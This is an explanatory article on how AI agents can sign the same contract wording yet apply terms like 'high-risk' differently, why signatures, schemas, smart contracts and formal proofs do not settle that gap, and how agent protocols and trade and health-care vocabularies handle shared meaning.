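# Shared meaning between AI agents and the limits of machine-verified agreements

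## How two agents can accept the same words and mean different things

An AI agent is a software system that acts on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. Most current agents combine a large language model, which reads and writes text, with ordinary software that turns the model's output into actions such as sending a message, placing an order or accepting an offer. Some agents already make deals. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for Australia's industry department, describes agents from the company Pactum that negotiate with suppliers for the retailer Walmart within fixed limits. The suppliers are still people, but the study treats the use of agents to negotiate for them as a near-term extension of a working system.

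A program can reliably confirm that two agents signed the same text, character for character, and can often confirm that a coded condition came true, such as the arrival of a payment before a date. But the message standards that agents use don't establish whether both sides apply the words to the same things. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) gives the example of a travel agent's message to a booking agent. The message is perfectly formed, and the receiving program can extract the task from it, but nothing in the protocol ensures that both sides interpret "New York" or "book_flight" the same way. A2A, a protocol for messages between agents, also imposes no common vocabulary, according to *Beyond Message Passing* (2026), though an agent that receives an unclear request may send back a question.

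A term is a word or phrase in an agreement, such as "high-risk". A concept is whatever inside an agent determines which cases it applies the term to: a written rule, a score from a trained model, or the way a language model happens to respond to the phrase. The term's extension for that agent is the set of cases the agent applies it to. Both parties to an agreement can read its terms, but neither can see the other's concepts, so they can apply the same term to different cases without noticing.

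In the strict sense, an ontology is an explicit conceptualisation of a domain, meaning a list of the kinds of thing a system recognises and the relations between them. *An Analysis of Ontology Mismatches; Heterogeneity versus Interoperability*, by Visser, Jones and colleagues, takes this definition from the computer scientist Thomas Gruber. People also use the word loosely for the concepts implicit in a trained model. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025) draws the same distinction between systems that commit to a published ontology and systems whose meaning is "in the model". Two parties have shared semantics when they mean the same thing by their terms, at least in the cases that matter to the agreement.

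### A contract about payments

Suppose agent A, acting for a retailer, buys a monitoring service from agent B, acting for a payments company. Both agents sign a contract whose one operative line is "flag every high-risk payment within one hour". Of the 1,000 payments that then go through, A's concept of high-risk covers 80 and B's covers 50, with 45 in common.

| | B: high-risk | B: not high-risk | Total |
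|---|---|---|---|
| A: high-risk | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| A: not high-risk | 5 | 915 | 920 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

B flags all 50 of its payments within the hour, which is perfect performance under its reading of the contract. Under A's reading, B caught 45 of 80 high-risk payments (56%), missed 35 and raised five false alarms. Neither agent malfunctioned or deceived the other. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with an agent that sets policy and another that carries it out. The first reads "flag high-risk cases" broadly, the second reads it narrowly, and the failure goes unnoticed until a breach occurs.

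How well A and B agree depends heavily on the measure. The simplest is raw agreement, the share of payments on which both give the same verdict. Both flag 45 of the 1,000 payments and both leave 915 alone, so their raw agreement is 96%. This figure is a weak basis for a contract, because 915 of the 960 agreements concern payments that both agents leave alone, and the contract is about the others. A program that never flagged anything would be worthless as a monitoring service, but it would still agree with A on 920 payments, or 92%.

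A second measure, the Jaccard index, includes only the payments that at least one agent calls high-risk. There are 85 of these, and both agents call 45 of them high-risk, an overlap of 53%. Adding 9,000 routine payments that neither agent calls high-risk to the example would raise raw agreement to 99.6% but leave the overlap at 53%.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960 for comparing human raters, takes another route and subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce. Its formula is

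κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement to expect if each party handed out its verdicts at random, at its own usual rate. A says "high-risk" 8% of the time and B 5%. By chance both would say it on 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.4% of payments, and both would withhold it on 0.92 × 0.95 = 87.4%, so p_e is 0.878. Kappa is then 0.082 / 0.122, or about 0.67, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is what chance would give.

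The three numbers can differ much more widely. If two agents each flag 20 payments out of 1,000 and have none in common, they still agree on 96% of payments, as A and B do, but the overlap is zero and kappa is about −0.02. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* works through similar tables, with high observed agreement and a low or even negative kappa. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* traces the effect to outcomes that are very common, or to a rater who strongly favours one outcome.

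Statisticians call this a paradox, and some hold it against kappa. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* objects that the formula treats raters as guessers. Two competent doctors agree that most patients lack a rare disease because they can tell, but kappa gives them no credit for this, so it tends to understate their agreement on the rare disease. This is a fair objection to kappa as a measure of skill, but it matters less for a contract about rare payments, since a buyer loses little by ignoring credit for routine cases and a lot by trusting the 96%. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* recommends calculating kappa separately for each category, which seems safer.

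The figure that best reflects A's interests is 45 out of 80, because it uses the buyer's reading as the reference. On its own it is also misleading, since an agent that flagged all 1,000 payments would score 80 out of 80. The share of B's flags that A would accept, here 45 of 50, or 90%, corrects for this. Together, the two figures show that B's flags are mostly right, but B flags too few payments.

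### Ways in which meanings differ

The five payments that only B flags show that A and B use partly different criteria. If they ranked payments by the same notion of risk and only set different thresholds, the smaller set of flagged payments would lie entirely inside the larger one. People also differ in this way. *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity* reanalysed how participants sorted items into eight everyday categories. For most of the categories, participants fell into subgroups that applied different criteria, in addition to differing in how strict they were.

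Visser and his co-authors classified such mismatches in 1997, while trying to make independently built databases and knowledge systems work together. *Ontology Reconciliation*, by Hameed, Preece and Sleeman, later illustrated that classification and two others with the vocabularies of four real experts who advise people on personal computers. Most of the mismatches it describes fall into five types.

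| Kind of mismatch | An example from the literature | The same fault in the payment contract |
|---|---|---|
| Different boundary | "Memory" means RAM to two of the experts, and RAM plus video memory to the other two (Hameed and colleagues) | A counts any first payment to a new supplier, B only a large one |
| Different granularity | One university records students as "passed"; another separates "passed" from "deemed" to have passed (Visser and colleagues) | A has a single class, "high-risk"; B has "elevated" and "critical" |
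| A concept one party lacks | One system sorts animals into mammals and birds, another into carnivores and herbivores (Visser and colleagues) | A counts payments to firms that a sanctioned person owns; B holds no data on ownership |
| One name for two things | "Mitre" is a bishop's hat or a joint in woodwork (Visser and colleagues) | A means the risk of fraud, B the risk that the payer cannot pay |
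| Different units or reference data | One system gives lengths in miles, another in kilometres (Visser and colleagues) | B's hour starts when the payment settles, A's when the customer authorises it |

Some of these differences are harder to repair than others. A difference of units needs only a conversion factor, once somebody notices it. A difference of granularity may be repairable in only one direction. In the Liverpool and Cardiff university systems, for example, a program can translate Liverpool's "passed" and "deemed" into Cardiff's single "passed", losing some detail, but it cannot translate back because Cardiff never recorded which students were ill and received the benefit of the doubt. *Uncertainty in Automated Ontology Matching* (2023) reports that current tools for finding correspondences between ontologies also struggle with granularity, and could not connect a country in one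 ontology with its constituent parts in another. If a party lacks the concept altogether, rewording does not help until that party acquires the missing distinction and, often, the missing data.

Writing definitions into the contract helps, but less than one might expect. Visser's group split a definition into three components: the term, the expression that defines it, and the concept its author had in mind. Two ontologies can match on the first two and differ on the third. For example, both may define a "red mitre" as a mitre that is red, but the phrase refers to a piece of wood in one and a hat in the other. Two of the computer experts studied by Hameed and his co-authors defined "minimum specification" by the same three ingredients (a requirement, a PC and a user), but one meant the hardware a user requires and the other meant the system specification for software the user needs. Defining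 "high-risk" as "unusual for the customer and large" would likewise shift the question to what "unusual" and "large" mean. The definition may well reduce the number of disputed cases, but comparing the two agents' definitions will not show whether it did.

Visible differences are often the harmless ones. Brian Gaines and Mildred Shaw, who studied how to combine the knowledge of several experts, classified cases by whether the experts' terms match and whether their concepts match. When one expert says "processor" and another says "CPU" for the same component, someone notices the different words and asks. Nothing in the text reveals the difference when both experts use the same word for different concepts.

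These differences are unlikely to disappear as systems mature. According to Hameed, organisations keep separate ontologies because rival standards exist, each company describes its industry from its own position, and even a universal standard would go through versions. Schoenegger and colleagues note that two agents built on the same language model can also diverge if they are further trained on different examples, given different standing instructions by their operators, or updated separately.

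### Agreement with the other agent and agreement with the principal

Whether A and B mean the same thing is independent of whether each agent means what its own principal meant. Reid and colleagues give the two faults separate names. "Semantic divergence" occurs when agents from different organisations use overlapping vocabulary with different meanings. Even in a message with a fixed format, a field labelled "deadline" or "authorised" can have different operational meanings on each side. The "specification-execution gap" is the difference between what a principal intended by an instruction and how its agent interpreted it at runtime.

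In the payment example, suppose the retailer's own risk officer reviewed the 1,000 payments and picked exactly the 50 that B flagged. Then B did what the retailer wanted, the 35 "missed" payments reflect an error in A's concept, and a complaint from A would misrepresent the retailer it acts for. Suppose instead that the officer picked A's 80, but the payments company had always meant to sell a service that flags B's 50. Then each agent is faithful to its principal, but the contract still fails because the two organisations wanted different things and their agents agreed to wording that didn't show the difference.

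Perfect agreement between the agents does little to show that either one uses the words as its principal means them. A and B might flag the same 50 payments because both companies rent the same underlying language model. Reid's group lists this as a separate risk, since agents with a common base model have correlated blind spots. Such a pair would score 100%, 100% and 1 on the three measures above, but both principals could still be unhappy with which payments were flagged.

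An auditor who arrives after a dispute finds a text signed by both parties and a log of 50 flags, all timestamped on time. The log doesn't contain the 35 payments that A would have flagged, because B treated them as routine. Someone would find them only by applying A's concept, or the retailer's, to the payments that B passed. Reid and colleagues class this sort of miscommunication as a silent failure for much the same reason, since each agent acts on its own interpretation. They warn that recovery can stall while both principals maintain that their agent acted correctly, and both may be right under their own readings. The agents could also mean exactly the same thing but have no record that would convince a third party, so whether they share a meaning and whether an outsider can verify it are separate questions.

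### How much sameness a contract needs

Even for common nouns, people do not fully share concepts with each other, so requiring A and B to do so would set a stricter standard than people meet. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked 1,799 Americans questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. The questions covered ten animals and ten politicians, and participants answered each one twice. Individuals repeated their own answer 88% of the time, but two people picked at random agreed on a typical judgement only half the time. From the answers, the study inferred at least ten to thirty distinct variants of a typical word's meaning in the population. Participants were largely unaware of this variation. On most questions, they guessed that about two-thirds of others would agree with them, including on questions where almost nobody did.

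The last result is the worrying one for anyone who signs contracts. The others are easy to over-interpret, because similarity judgements measure the associations people have with a word. Two people who disagree about whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin would presumably still point to the same birds if asked for the finches. Their concepts can differ a great deal even if they apply the word to the same things in every case anyone has reason to check.

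Kabbach and Herbelot (2021), in *Avoiding Conflict*, use simulations with statistical models of word meaning to argue that speakers may not need similar concepts to communicate, and that communication is better described as avoiding conflict than as maximising agreement. They also recognise that if concepts only need to overlap sufficiently, someone has to specify how much overlap is sufficient, and that a threshold low enough to accept any two concepts would be meaningless.

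In ordinary conversation, there may be no general answer to how closely two speakers must agree to mean the same thing. A contract supplies at least most of an answer, because it fixes what the parties must do and therefore which cases matter. Two agents entering a contract should have to agree on those cases, but they don't need identical inner states. Schoenegger's group takes essentially this position when it asks only for low divergence in how two agents respond to shared, observable events. By this standard, A and B could have shared semantics for "high-risk payment" even if one used a hand-written rule and the other a neural network. They currently don't, because they classify 40 of the contract's 85 payments differently.

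"Matter" allows some payments to count more than others. If the 35 payments that B missed were all for less than ten euros, the retailer might not care, but if one of them emptied its account, the other 999 verdicts would not make up for it. The standard also covers future payments. Two agents that sort today's 1,000 payments identically can differ on the next one, so a test on known cases can only estimate their agreement. The quality of that estimate depends on how many cases the test includes and how they were chosen.

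## What machine verification checks and what it leaves open

A verifier is a program or third party that checks whether a stated condition of an agreement holds. It could run five main kinds of check on the contract between A and B. All five can succeed even if the agents disagree about which payments are high-risk.

| Check | What goes in | What comes out | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash and signature | The contract text, both signatures and both public keys | Valid or invalid | The holders of both keys signed exactly this text |
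| Schema validation | A message from B and a list of required fields and types | Valid, or a list of errors | The message has the right form |
| Smart contract | A coded rule and the data it refers to | An action, such as releasing B's fee | The rule ran as written on that data |
| Formal verification | B's program and a specification written in logic | A proof, a counterexample or no answer | The program meets the specification on every permitted input |
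| Proof of inference | A fingerprint of a model, an input, an output and a proof | Valid or invalid | That model produces that output from that input |

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short number of fixed length. The same text always gives the same hash, and with a sound function nobody can feasibly find a second text with that hash. Each agent signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The hash depends only on the exact characters in the text, so changing "one hour" to "60 minutes" makes both signatures fail even though the obligation is the same. Both signatures remain valid if B retrains the model that scores its payments, although B may then flag different payments.

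A schema lists the fields a message must contain, the type of each field and sometimes the permitted values. For example, it might require B to report each payment with an identifier, a time and a risk level of either "high" or "normal". A message with a word in the time field would fail the check, but one that labelled a payment to a sanctioned firm "normal" would pass, because the schema specifies which labels B may use but not which payments should get them.

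Schemas help with requests that leave something out. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* proposes that two agents agree on a versioned schema before they start, so software on the receiving side can check each request against it. If a flight booking needs an airport code and the request only has "New York", the software sends back a query about that field. In tests with the model Claude Sonnet, this method scored 52% on ambiguous general-knowledge questions, against 35% for blind guessing, and 72% on ambiguous flight bookings, against 0%. Most of the gain on the questions disappeared when the model could not see the list of possible readings. The gain on the bookings remained, since it takes no special knowledge to notice that a customer hasn't named an airline. These results come from single runs in which a program always answered the queries correctly. They also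 provide little evidence about "high-risk", because B's reports have no missing field and nobody has drawn up a list of the term's possible readings.

A smart contract is a program, usually on a blockchain, that carries out an agreed rule automatically. It could hold B's monthly fee and release it if B flagged every listed payment on time. Coral, an agent network described in *Beyond Message Passing*, pays for completed tasks this way. The money stays in a vault on the Solana blockchain until the recorded criteria for fulfilment are met.

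Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a program has a given property for every input the specification allows, including payments that nobody has made yet. Running the program checks only the inputs used in that run.

A cryptographic proof of inference shows that a specific model produced a specific output. B first commits to a model by publishing a hash of its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. B can later prove that this model gave a certain payment a risk score of 0.31. A can check the proof without rerunning the model and, in "zero-knowledge" versions, without seeing the weights. The proof stops B from secretly swapping in a cheaper model or inventing a score. It doesn't show that 0.31 was a sensible score for that payment, or that the record B fed into the model was complete.

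### The step where "high-risk" becomes a test

Signatures and schemas can treat "high-risk" as a string of characters. A smart contract can't, and neither can a formal proof. Before either can start, someone has to replace the term with a computable test, a procedure that takes a payment's record and returns yes or no. Suppose the drafters choose "the fraud score is at least 0.8" and call this test T. The specification then reads:

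for every payment p, if T(p) is true, then B flags p within 3,600 seconds.

The phrase "flag every high-risk payment" does not specify a score, a cut-off or the data behind the score, so the drafters had to choose all three. A test written by A would select 80 of the 1,000 payments in the earlier example, while one written by B would select 50. A prover could correctly show that B's existing program meets the specification under B's test and violates it under A's.

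The name of the test does not affect the proof either. If a programmer renamed `high_risk` to `purple` throughout the program and the specification, the proof checker would still accept the result. The mathematician David Hilbert reportedly made the same point about geometry, saying that its theorems should still hold if the words "points, lines and planes" were replaced with "tables, chairs and beer mugs".

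The proof gives A what it wanted only if T selects every payment A regards as high-risk. B relies on T never selecting a payment B regards as routine, since otherwise B has promised more work than it meant to. No test can meet both conditions in the payment example, because T must either select or exclude each of the 35 payments that A regards as high-risk and B regards as routine. Verification can't remove this conflict, but writing T may well reveal it, which is a benefit of putting an agreement into code.

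In principle, a verifier could sometimes prove the further premise as well. If each agent's concept is a fixed program, a prover could compare the two programs and show that they classify every possible payment record the same way. That would establish that the agents share a concept, beyond agreeing on a text. This is feasible for short hand-written rules, but nobody appears to have a practical way to do it for large language models. The proof would also not cover what the principals mean. The retailer's risk officer is not a program, and any formal statement of what she means by "high-risk" is another test that somebody wrote and may have got wrong.

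### Terms that the machine defines

Parties can avoid much of this trouble by choosing different terms. An account balance on a ledger is the number the ledger holds for that account, so there is no separate fact the number has to match. The same is true of a file's hash, and nearly true of a timestamp once the parties have named the clock and the event it records. An agreement to transfer 500 units if a file with a given hash arrives before a given time leaves almost nothing to interpret. This is a good reply to the argument above, and it covers a good deal of commerce.

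The reply also applies to more than balances and timestamps, because parties can turn an ordinary term into a machine-defined one. A and B could agree that a payment is high-risk if version 3.2 of a named fraud model, identified by its hash, gives the payment's record a score of 0.8 or more. Loan contracts between people do something similar when they tie the interest rate to a named agency's rating of the borrower. The lender and borrower only need to agree on whose rating counts, even if they have different views of what makes a company creditworthy. With a proof of inference added, an outsider could check every step from the signed text to the score to the flag.

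If A and B dispute whether a particular payment was high-risk, the named model's output settles the question, regardless of either agent's own concept of high-risk. But the result may not be what either party wanted. Suppose the model selects 60 payments, of which 50 are among the 80 that A cares about. B fulfills the contract perfectly by flagging those 60, so A can't claim a breach even though the service misses 30 of the payments it cares about.

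Such a clause has other drawbacks. The risk officer can read "high-risk" and form some idea of what her company is buying, but she can't get that from a model's weights. Anyone who learns the cut-off can try to arrange payments that score 0.79. A frozen model will tend to miss new kinds of fraud, while a clause that allows updates lets whoever maintains the model change the definition. The two companies may also fill in a field of the payment record, such as "supplier country", differently, which would move the problem from the term to the inputs.

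Even so, the clause is often sensible. For small routine payments, a quick and certain verdict probably matters more than an exact match with either side's view. Before they sign, both sides can also run the model on last year's payments to see how much its verdicts differ from their own.

### What agent protocols support

Agents could also sort out meaning as they exchange messages, if their protocols provided for it. *Beyond Message Passing*, published in April 2026 by Dun Yuan and colleagues, compares 18 agent communication protocols on nine dimensions. Three concern the connection (transport, streaming and security), three the form of messages (schema, task lifecycle and error handling) and three their meaning (clarification, context alignment and verification). A tick means the protocol has explicit support, a triangle means support is partial or depends on the implementation, and a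 cross means there is little or no explicit support.

The survey marks thirteen protocols as supporting transport and twelve as supporting schemas. It marks only three as supporting clarification (A2A, Agora and PXP) and five as supporting verification (Agora, PXP, ANP, LMOS and the spatial population protocols family). It argues that developers as a result have to handle meaning themselves, in prompts and custom code, which makes systems harder to maintain and connect.

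The survey calls its table a "comparative interpretive summary", based mainly on official specifications and stated design goals, and the scores need careful reading. The table gives Coral partial support for clarification, but the text describes clarification in Coral as largely absent. The five ticks for verification also stand for very different things. Spatial population protocols are a theoretical model that guarantees robots will end up with consistent coordinates in a common system. ANP and LMOS link the words in an agent's description of itself to published vocabularies, and tie that description to a cryptographic identity. PXP comes closest to testing meaning, since both sides give a prediction and an explanation, compare them, and then ratify, refute, revise or reject. But it was designed for exchanges between a person and a language model.

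The Model Context Protocol (MCP) from Anthropic, one of the best-known protocols, illustrates the limits. It connects agents to tools and data, and it gets a cross on all three dimensions of meaning. The cross for clarification seems a little harsh, because MCP's June 2025 revision added elicitation, which lets a tool provider ask the user for missing information.

A2A gets a tick for the clarifying questions mentioned earlier, but only a triangle for verification. In the survey's example, an agent that has to book a flight to Springfield asks which Springfield the sender means. This works if the receiving agent notices the ambiguity, which is easy here because several American cities are called Springfield. The survey also mentions "high-risk" as a term that agents may define differently, but it looks clear to both A and B, so neither has a reason to ask.

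### Agora's hashed protocol documents

Agora is marked as supporting both clarification and verification. *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) describes its design, which lets agents write their own protocols. Two agents begin in natural language. If they expect to exchange many similar messages, they negotiate a protocol document, a plain-text description of those messages, and identify it by its hash.

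Each later message contains the hash, a list of places to download the document from, and the body of the request. A receiver that lacks the document fetches it and checks that the hash matches. It then either rejects the protocol or answers, using a language model or a program that a language model wrote from the document. The matching hash shows that both agents hold the same text. Agora uses SHA-1, which is a weak choice because researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash in 2017. A newer hash function would fix this weakness.

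In one demonstration, an agent that manages bookings for guided tours in London negotiates with a weather service's agent. They agree that a request will contain a date and a location. The reply will contain a temperature in degrees Celsius, precipitation in millimetres and a condition, which must be "sunny", "cloudy", "rainy" or "snowy". During the negotiation, both agents describe the protocol as simple and unambiguous.

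The example in the finished document is a day in New York with 5 mm of precipitation and the condition "cloudy". In the same demonstration, the weather agent described a London day with 12 mm as "rainy". A day presumably becomes "rainy" somewhere between the two amounts, but the document doesn't specify where, or whether the temperature is the day's maximum or its average.

Each agent then has its own program written from this text. The two programs refer to the same hash, but nothing in Agora compares how they interpret the four conditions. The tour agent could treat "cloudy" as dry while the weather service uses it for days with some rain. Here the tour agent can use the figure in millimetres instead, which is a better guide than the word for warning customers about heavy rain. A report that a payment is "high-risk" may not include a figure that the receiving agent could use in the same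 way.

Marro and colleagues report measurements of cost. In a network of 100 agents that handled 1,000 requests, Agora reduced the cost of language-model calls from $36.23 to $7.67, largely by having programs take over from language models. If a program uses the wrong meaning for a term, however, it will repeat the error on every request, with no language model reading the individual messages that might catch it.

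*Beyond Message Passing* says that Agora's documents state the task's purpose and its conditions for success. The weather document does little of this. It consists of a name, a one-sentence description, the two message formats and the example.

### Signed payment mandates

AP2, a protocol Google announced in September 2025 for purchases by AI agents, has stricter rules about what the parties may leave undefined. It centres on the mandate, a signed record of what a user has authorised. The launch version had separate mandates for the user's intent, the cart and the payment, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the version current in mid-2026, instead has a checkout mandate for what the agent buys and a payment mandate for how it pays.

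If the user is present, the merchant signs the final checkout, an interface with no language model displays it, and the user approves and signs it. The merchant then checks that the hash in the mandate matches the checkout it issued. UCP, a commerce protocol that integrates with AP2, requires software to put the data into a standard form before signing, so differences in layout don't change the result. The shopping platform's signature also covers the merchant's signature, which ties both to the same terms. Little remains open to interpretation, mainly because a person has looked at the actual purchase.

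The wording matters more when the user is absent. The user signs an "open" mandate in advance, which lists constraints such as a budget. The agent later assembles a purchase, signs a "closed" mandate with its own key and presents both. The merchant must evaluate every constraint on the checkout in deterministic code, so it cannot leave the judgement to a language model. Anyone who wants a new kind of constraint must define a unique type, a schema and the algorithm that evaluates it. Under this rule, A and B would have had to write a test for "high-risk" before using it as a constraint, and they would have disagreed about that test.

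AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who asks for two tickets to a concert as soon as they become available, close to the main stage and for no more than $1,000. The number of tickets and the price translate directly into constraints. "Close to the main stage" is vaguer, and the merchant can check it only if it is translated into something like a list of seating sections.

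The shopping agent makes that translation, and how it does so is outside AP2's scope. As a safeguard, the documentation requires the agent to repeat back to the user what it thinks it should buy and get the user's approval. It also lets a merchant bring the user back to confirm the conditions if the merchant is unsure whether it can meet the request, for instance because the user named no specific product.

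One of the documentation's principles, "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action", describes the process well from the signature onwards. Before the signature, a language model infers what the user wants, and the user checks its paraphrase. If the user approves "sections A to D" without knowing that section D has a pillar in front of it, the resulting purchase will still pass every later check. According to AP2, once the signatures and hashes pass, the mandates can serve as evidence in a dispute of what the user and each of the other parties saw, which is a more modest claim than the principle suggests.

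## Published vocabularies and their record in trade, health care and agent systems

Two parties that can't see each other's concepts can agree to use a third party's definitions. Trade and health care have worked this way for decades. A standards body publishes identifiers for things or kinds of thing, a definition for each identifier, and message formats with fields for the identifiers. Each organisation maps its own data to the standard, for example by deciding that its item "TOM-400" is the product with a certain published number. A thousand organisations need a thousand mappings, whereas translating directly between every pair would take 499,500.

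Someone in each organisation still has to decide which published identifier fits a local item. A computer can check that the identifier exists, but it usually can't check whether it fits the item.

### A purchase order

Suppose the retailer in the payment example orders 40 cases of tinned tomatoes by electronic data interchange (EDI), the exchange of business documents as structured messages. North American companies mostly use formats from the standards committee X12, while EDIFACT, which the United Nations maintains, is more common elsewhere. In X12's purchase order, the main line might read:

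`PO1*1*40*CA*14.40**UK*10614141000415`

This is line 1 of the order, for 40 cases at 14.40 each. "UK" indicates that a 14-digit product number follows and does not refer to Britain. EDIFACT's order message puts the same information in separate segments for product, quantity and price.

The long number is a Global Trade Item Number (GTIN). The organisation GS1 licenses a prefix to each company, which then numbers its own products. A single tin and a case of twelve have different GTINs. The last digit is calculated from the others, so software can catch most typing errors. A second GS1 number, the Global Location Number, identifies the warehouse that should receive the goods.

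The supplier's system first acknowledges that it could read the message, then accepts, changes or rejects the order in a separate message. If the retailer's catalogue lists the tomatoes under the wrong GTIN, the warehouse receives pallets of a different product and a person there notices the error.

Companies still interpret the details in their own ways. The X12 order format has many optional segments, so large retailers publish implementation guides that tell suppliers which ones to fill in and how, and two retailers that both follow X12 can require different messages. An order line may contain the buyer's own part number instead of a GTIN. Requested delivery and requested shipment have separate date codes, but the two companies may still have to agree on whether "delivery" means a lorry at the gate or goods on the shelf. Assigning a GTIN also takes judgement, because the brand owner decides,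 within GS1's rules, whether a changed recipe makes a new product. GTINs work in large part because everyone else defers to that decision.

### A laboratory result

Health care systems mainly exchange messages in formats from Health Level Seven (HL7), a standards organisation whose version 2 format dates from the late 1980s. *A Characterization of Local LOINC Mapping for Laboratory Tests* (Lin et al., 2010) called HL7 the most common message standard for clinical data.

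Suppose a hospital laboratory detects the Covid virus in a patient's sample. Its own system stores the test under a local code such as "COVPCR". Someone at the laboratory has already mapped that code to LOINC, a published vocabulary of tests and measurements. The result gets a code from SNOMED CT, a much larger vocabulary of clinical concepts. In this arrangement LOINC identifies the question and SNOMED CT the answer, as Cholan, Pappas and colleagues (2022), in *Encoding laboratory testing data*, explain. The version 2 message then contains a line like this:

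`OBX|1|CWE|94500-6^SARS-CoV-2 RNA^LN||260373001^Detected^SCT||||||F`

The first long code identifies the test in LOINC, the second is the SNOMED CT code for the answer "Detected", and the F marks the result as final. FHIR, HL7's newer standard, keeps both codes unchanged but represents the result as an "Observation", a small record with its own web address that other systems can request.

Both formats leave many choices to implementers. Version 2 lets a hospital add its own segments. FHIR's base standard requires an Observation to have a status and a code, but not a value or a patient, and anyone can define extensions for additional data. National implementation guides add requirements, much as retailers' guides do for orders.

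Choosing the LOINC code also takes judgement. Each code specifies the substance measured, the kind of quantity, the timing, the specimen, the scale and sometimes the method. The code above covers any respiratory specimen, while another covers only nasopharyngeal samples tested with a different detection technique. One laboratory might reasonably choose a general code where another chooses a specific one.

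### Correct codes and matching codes

In *Correctness of Voluntary LOINC Mapping for Laboratory Tests in Three Large Institutions*, Lin, Vreeman and colleagues reviewed 884 tests that three American institutions had mapped to LOINC codes themselves. Four had completely unrelated codes. Two of these, both called "EPI CELL-UR", meant epithelial cells in urine but were mapped to the hormone epinephrine. Another 36 had an error in at least one part of the code, which brings the overall error rate to 4.5%.

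The reviewers had to work from local names and results, and they couldn't confirm the specimen type for 562 tests, so they may have missed some errors. Where a name was vague, they inferred its meaning from how the laboratory used it. For example, "red blood cells" could refer to blood or to spinal fluid, but typical values for the two differ so much that the results show which one is meant. The reviewers call such a profile of values and units an "extensional definition".

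Cholan and colleagues compared the LOINC codes used by five medical centres with those used by the manufacturers of their testing equipment. The codes differed for 136 of 331 tests (41%). Some centres had chosen a valid code that left out the method. Others had a code for a quantity where the manufacturer had one for a yes-or-no result. In one case the centre may have known more, because its code specified urine collected over 24 hours, which the manufacturer had no way of knowing.

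One centre accounts for 108 of the 136 mismatches behind the 41% figure, and the comparison there was less precise because the centre hadn't supplied the exact models of its instruments. Across the other four centres, 28 of 132 codes (21%) didn't match, and at one of them all 29 codes matched. Even so, 21% is far higher than the error rate in the earlier audit, partly because the two studies measured different things. Lin's group could count a code as wrong only if something in the local name or results contradicted it, while Cholan's group compared two parties' choices. Cholan's measure is more relevant to two agents that need to understand each other, because a program that searches for one code will miss results filed under another, even if both codes are defensible.

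SNOMED CT shows a similar pattern. *Exploring the consistency, quality and challenges in manual and automated coding* (Del-Pinto, Demetriou and colleagues, 2025) reports on two rheumatologists who independently coded the same lines from hospital letters, choosing from more than 100,000 codes for clinical findings. They chose identical codes 73% of the time overall, 82% on lines with a single finding and 8% on lines with several. Most of the differences were small, with 95% of their choices within three steps of each other in SNOMED CT's hierarchy.

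A panel of clinicians judged 98% of the two doctors' codes good or acceptable. This figure may be too high, since both doctors sat on the panel and the panel could see their codes, but it suggests that people can usually tolerate the differences between codes. Distance in the hierarchy is a less reliable guide to which codes people will accept. For example, the panel rejected "disorder of colon" as a code for "mild colitis", although it was only one step from the correct code.

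Earlier studies found lower agreement. *Qualitative analysis of manual annotations of clinical text with SNOMED CT* cites one in which three professional coding companies agreed on 33% of concepts, and another in which three physicians agreed fully on 44% or 53%, depending on which software they used to search for codes. The software presumably didn't change how the physicians understood the diseases, so some of the disagreement comes from how people find a code, and better search tools could reduce it.

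### When both sides have the specification

Two of the centres in Cholan's study coded urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, as mass per volume, while the manufacturer coded it as moles per volume. A value of 14 milligrams per decilitre equals 5 millimoles per litre, so if a system received "14" without its unit and treated it as millimoles per litre, the recorded level would be almost three times the true one.

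NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999 after two programs used different units for the same data. According to the Mishap Investigation Board's *Phase I Report* (November 1999), ground software recorded the effect of small thruster firings in pound-force seconds. The navigation software read the numbers as newton-seconds and underestimated each effect by a factor of 4.45. The navigators had planned for the spacecraft to pass about 226 km above Mars, but it came within about 57 km, too low to survive.

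The project's interface specification already required newton-seconds, so the two teams had a shared definition. One program didn't follow it, and the checks before launch missed the error. The numbers looked normal in the file. The error could also be detected independently, because the thrusters' real effect showed up in the spacecraft's motion, and navigators did notice discrepancies during the flight. A and B have no such physical measurement they can use to settle who is right about a high-risk payment.

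### Documents that pass certification

The US government has paid hospitals and doctors to adopt certified electronic records, and from 2014 certified systems had to export patient summaries in an HL7 format called C-CDA. Researchers could then check whether passing an official test meant that other systems could interpret the data.

D'Amore, Mandel and colleagues (2014), in *Are Meaningful Use Stage 2 certified EHRs ready for interoperability?*, collected 91 documents about fictional patients from 21 applications, most of them certified, and examined one from each application in detail. The official validator, which mainly checks structure, found no errors in ten of the 21. One of the researchers had developed a scorecard that checks the use of codes and units, among other good practices, and the documents averaged 63% on it, with a range from 23% to 100%. The two sets of results were not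 correlated, which the researchers had expected because the tools check different things. A hospital could therefore infer almost nothing from a clean validation report about how a document would score on its content.

Their inspection found 615 errors and variations, even though they counted each problem only once per section of a document.

| Problem | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Optional information that some documents include and others omit | 161 | Only one document gave a method code, such as the patient's position during a blood-pressure reading |
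| Wrong or missing codes | 142 | The code for penicillin beside the word "codeine" |
| Wrong structure or placement | 110 | A vaccine among the test results |
| Incorrect data | 97 | A dose of "40 mg" where the entry should have been one tablet |
| Different expressions of the same fact | 52 | "Every day" in units of hours or of days |
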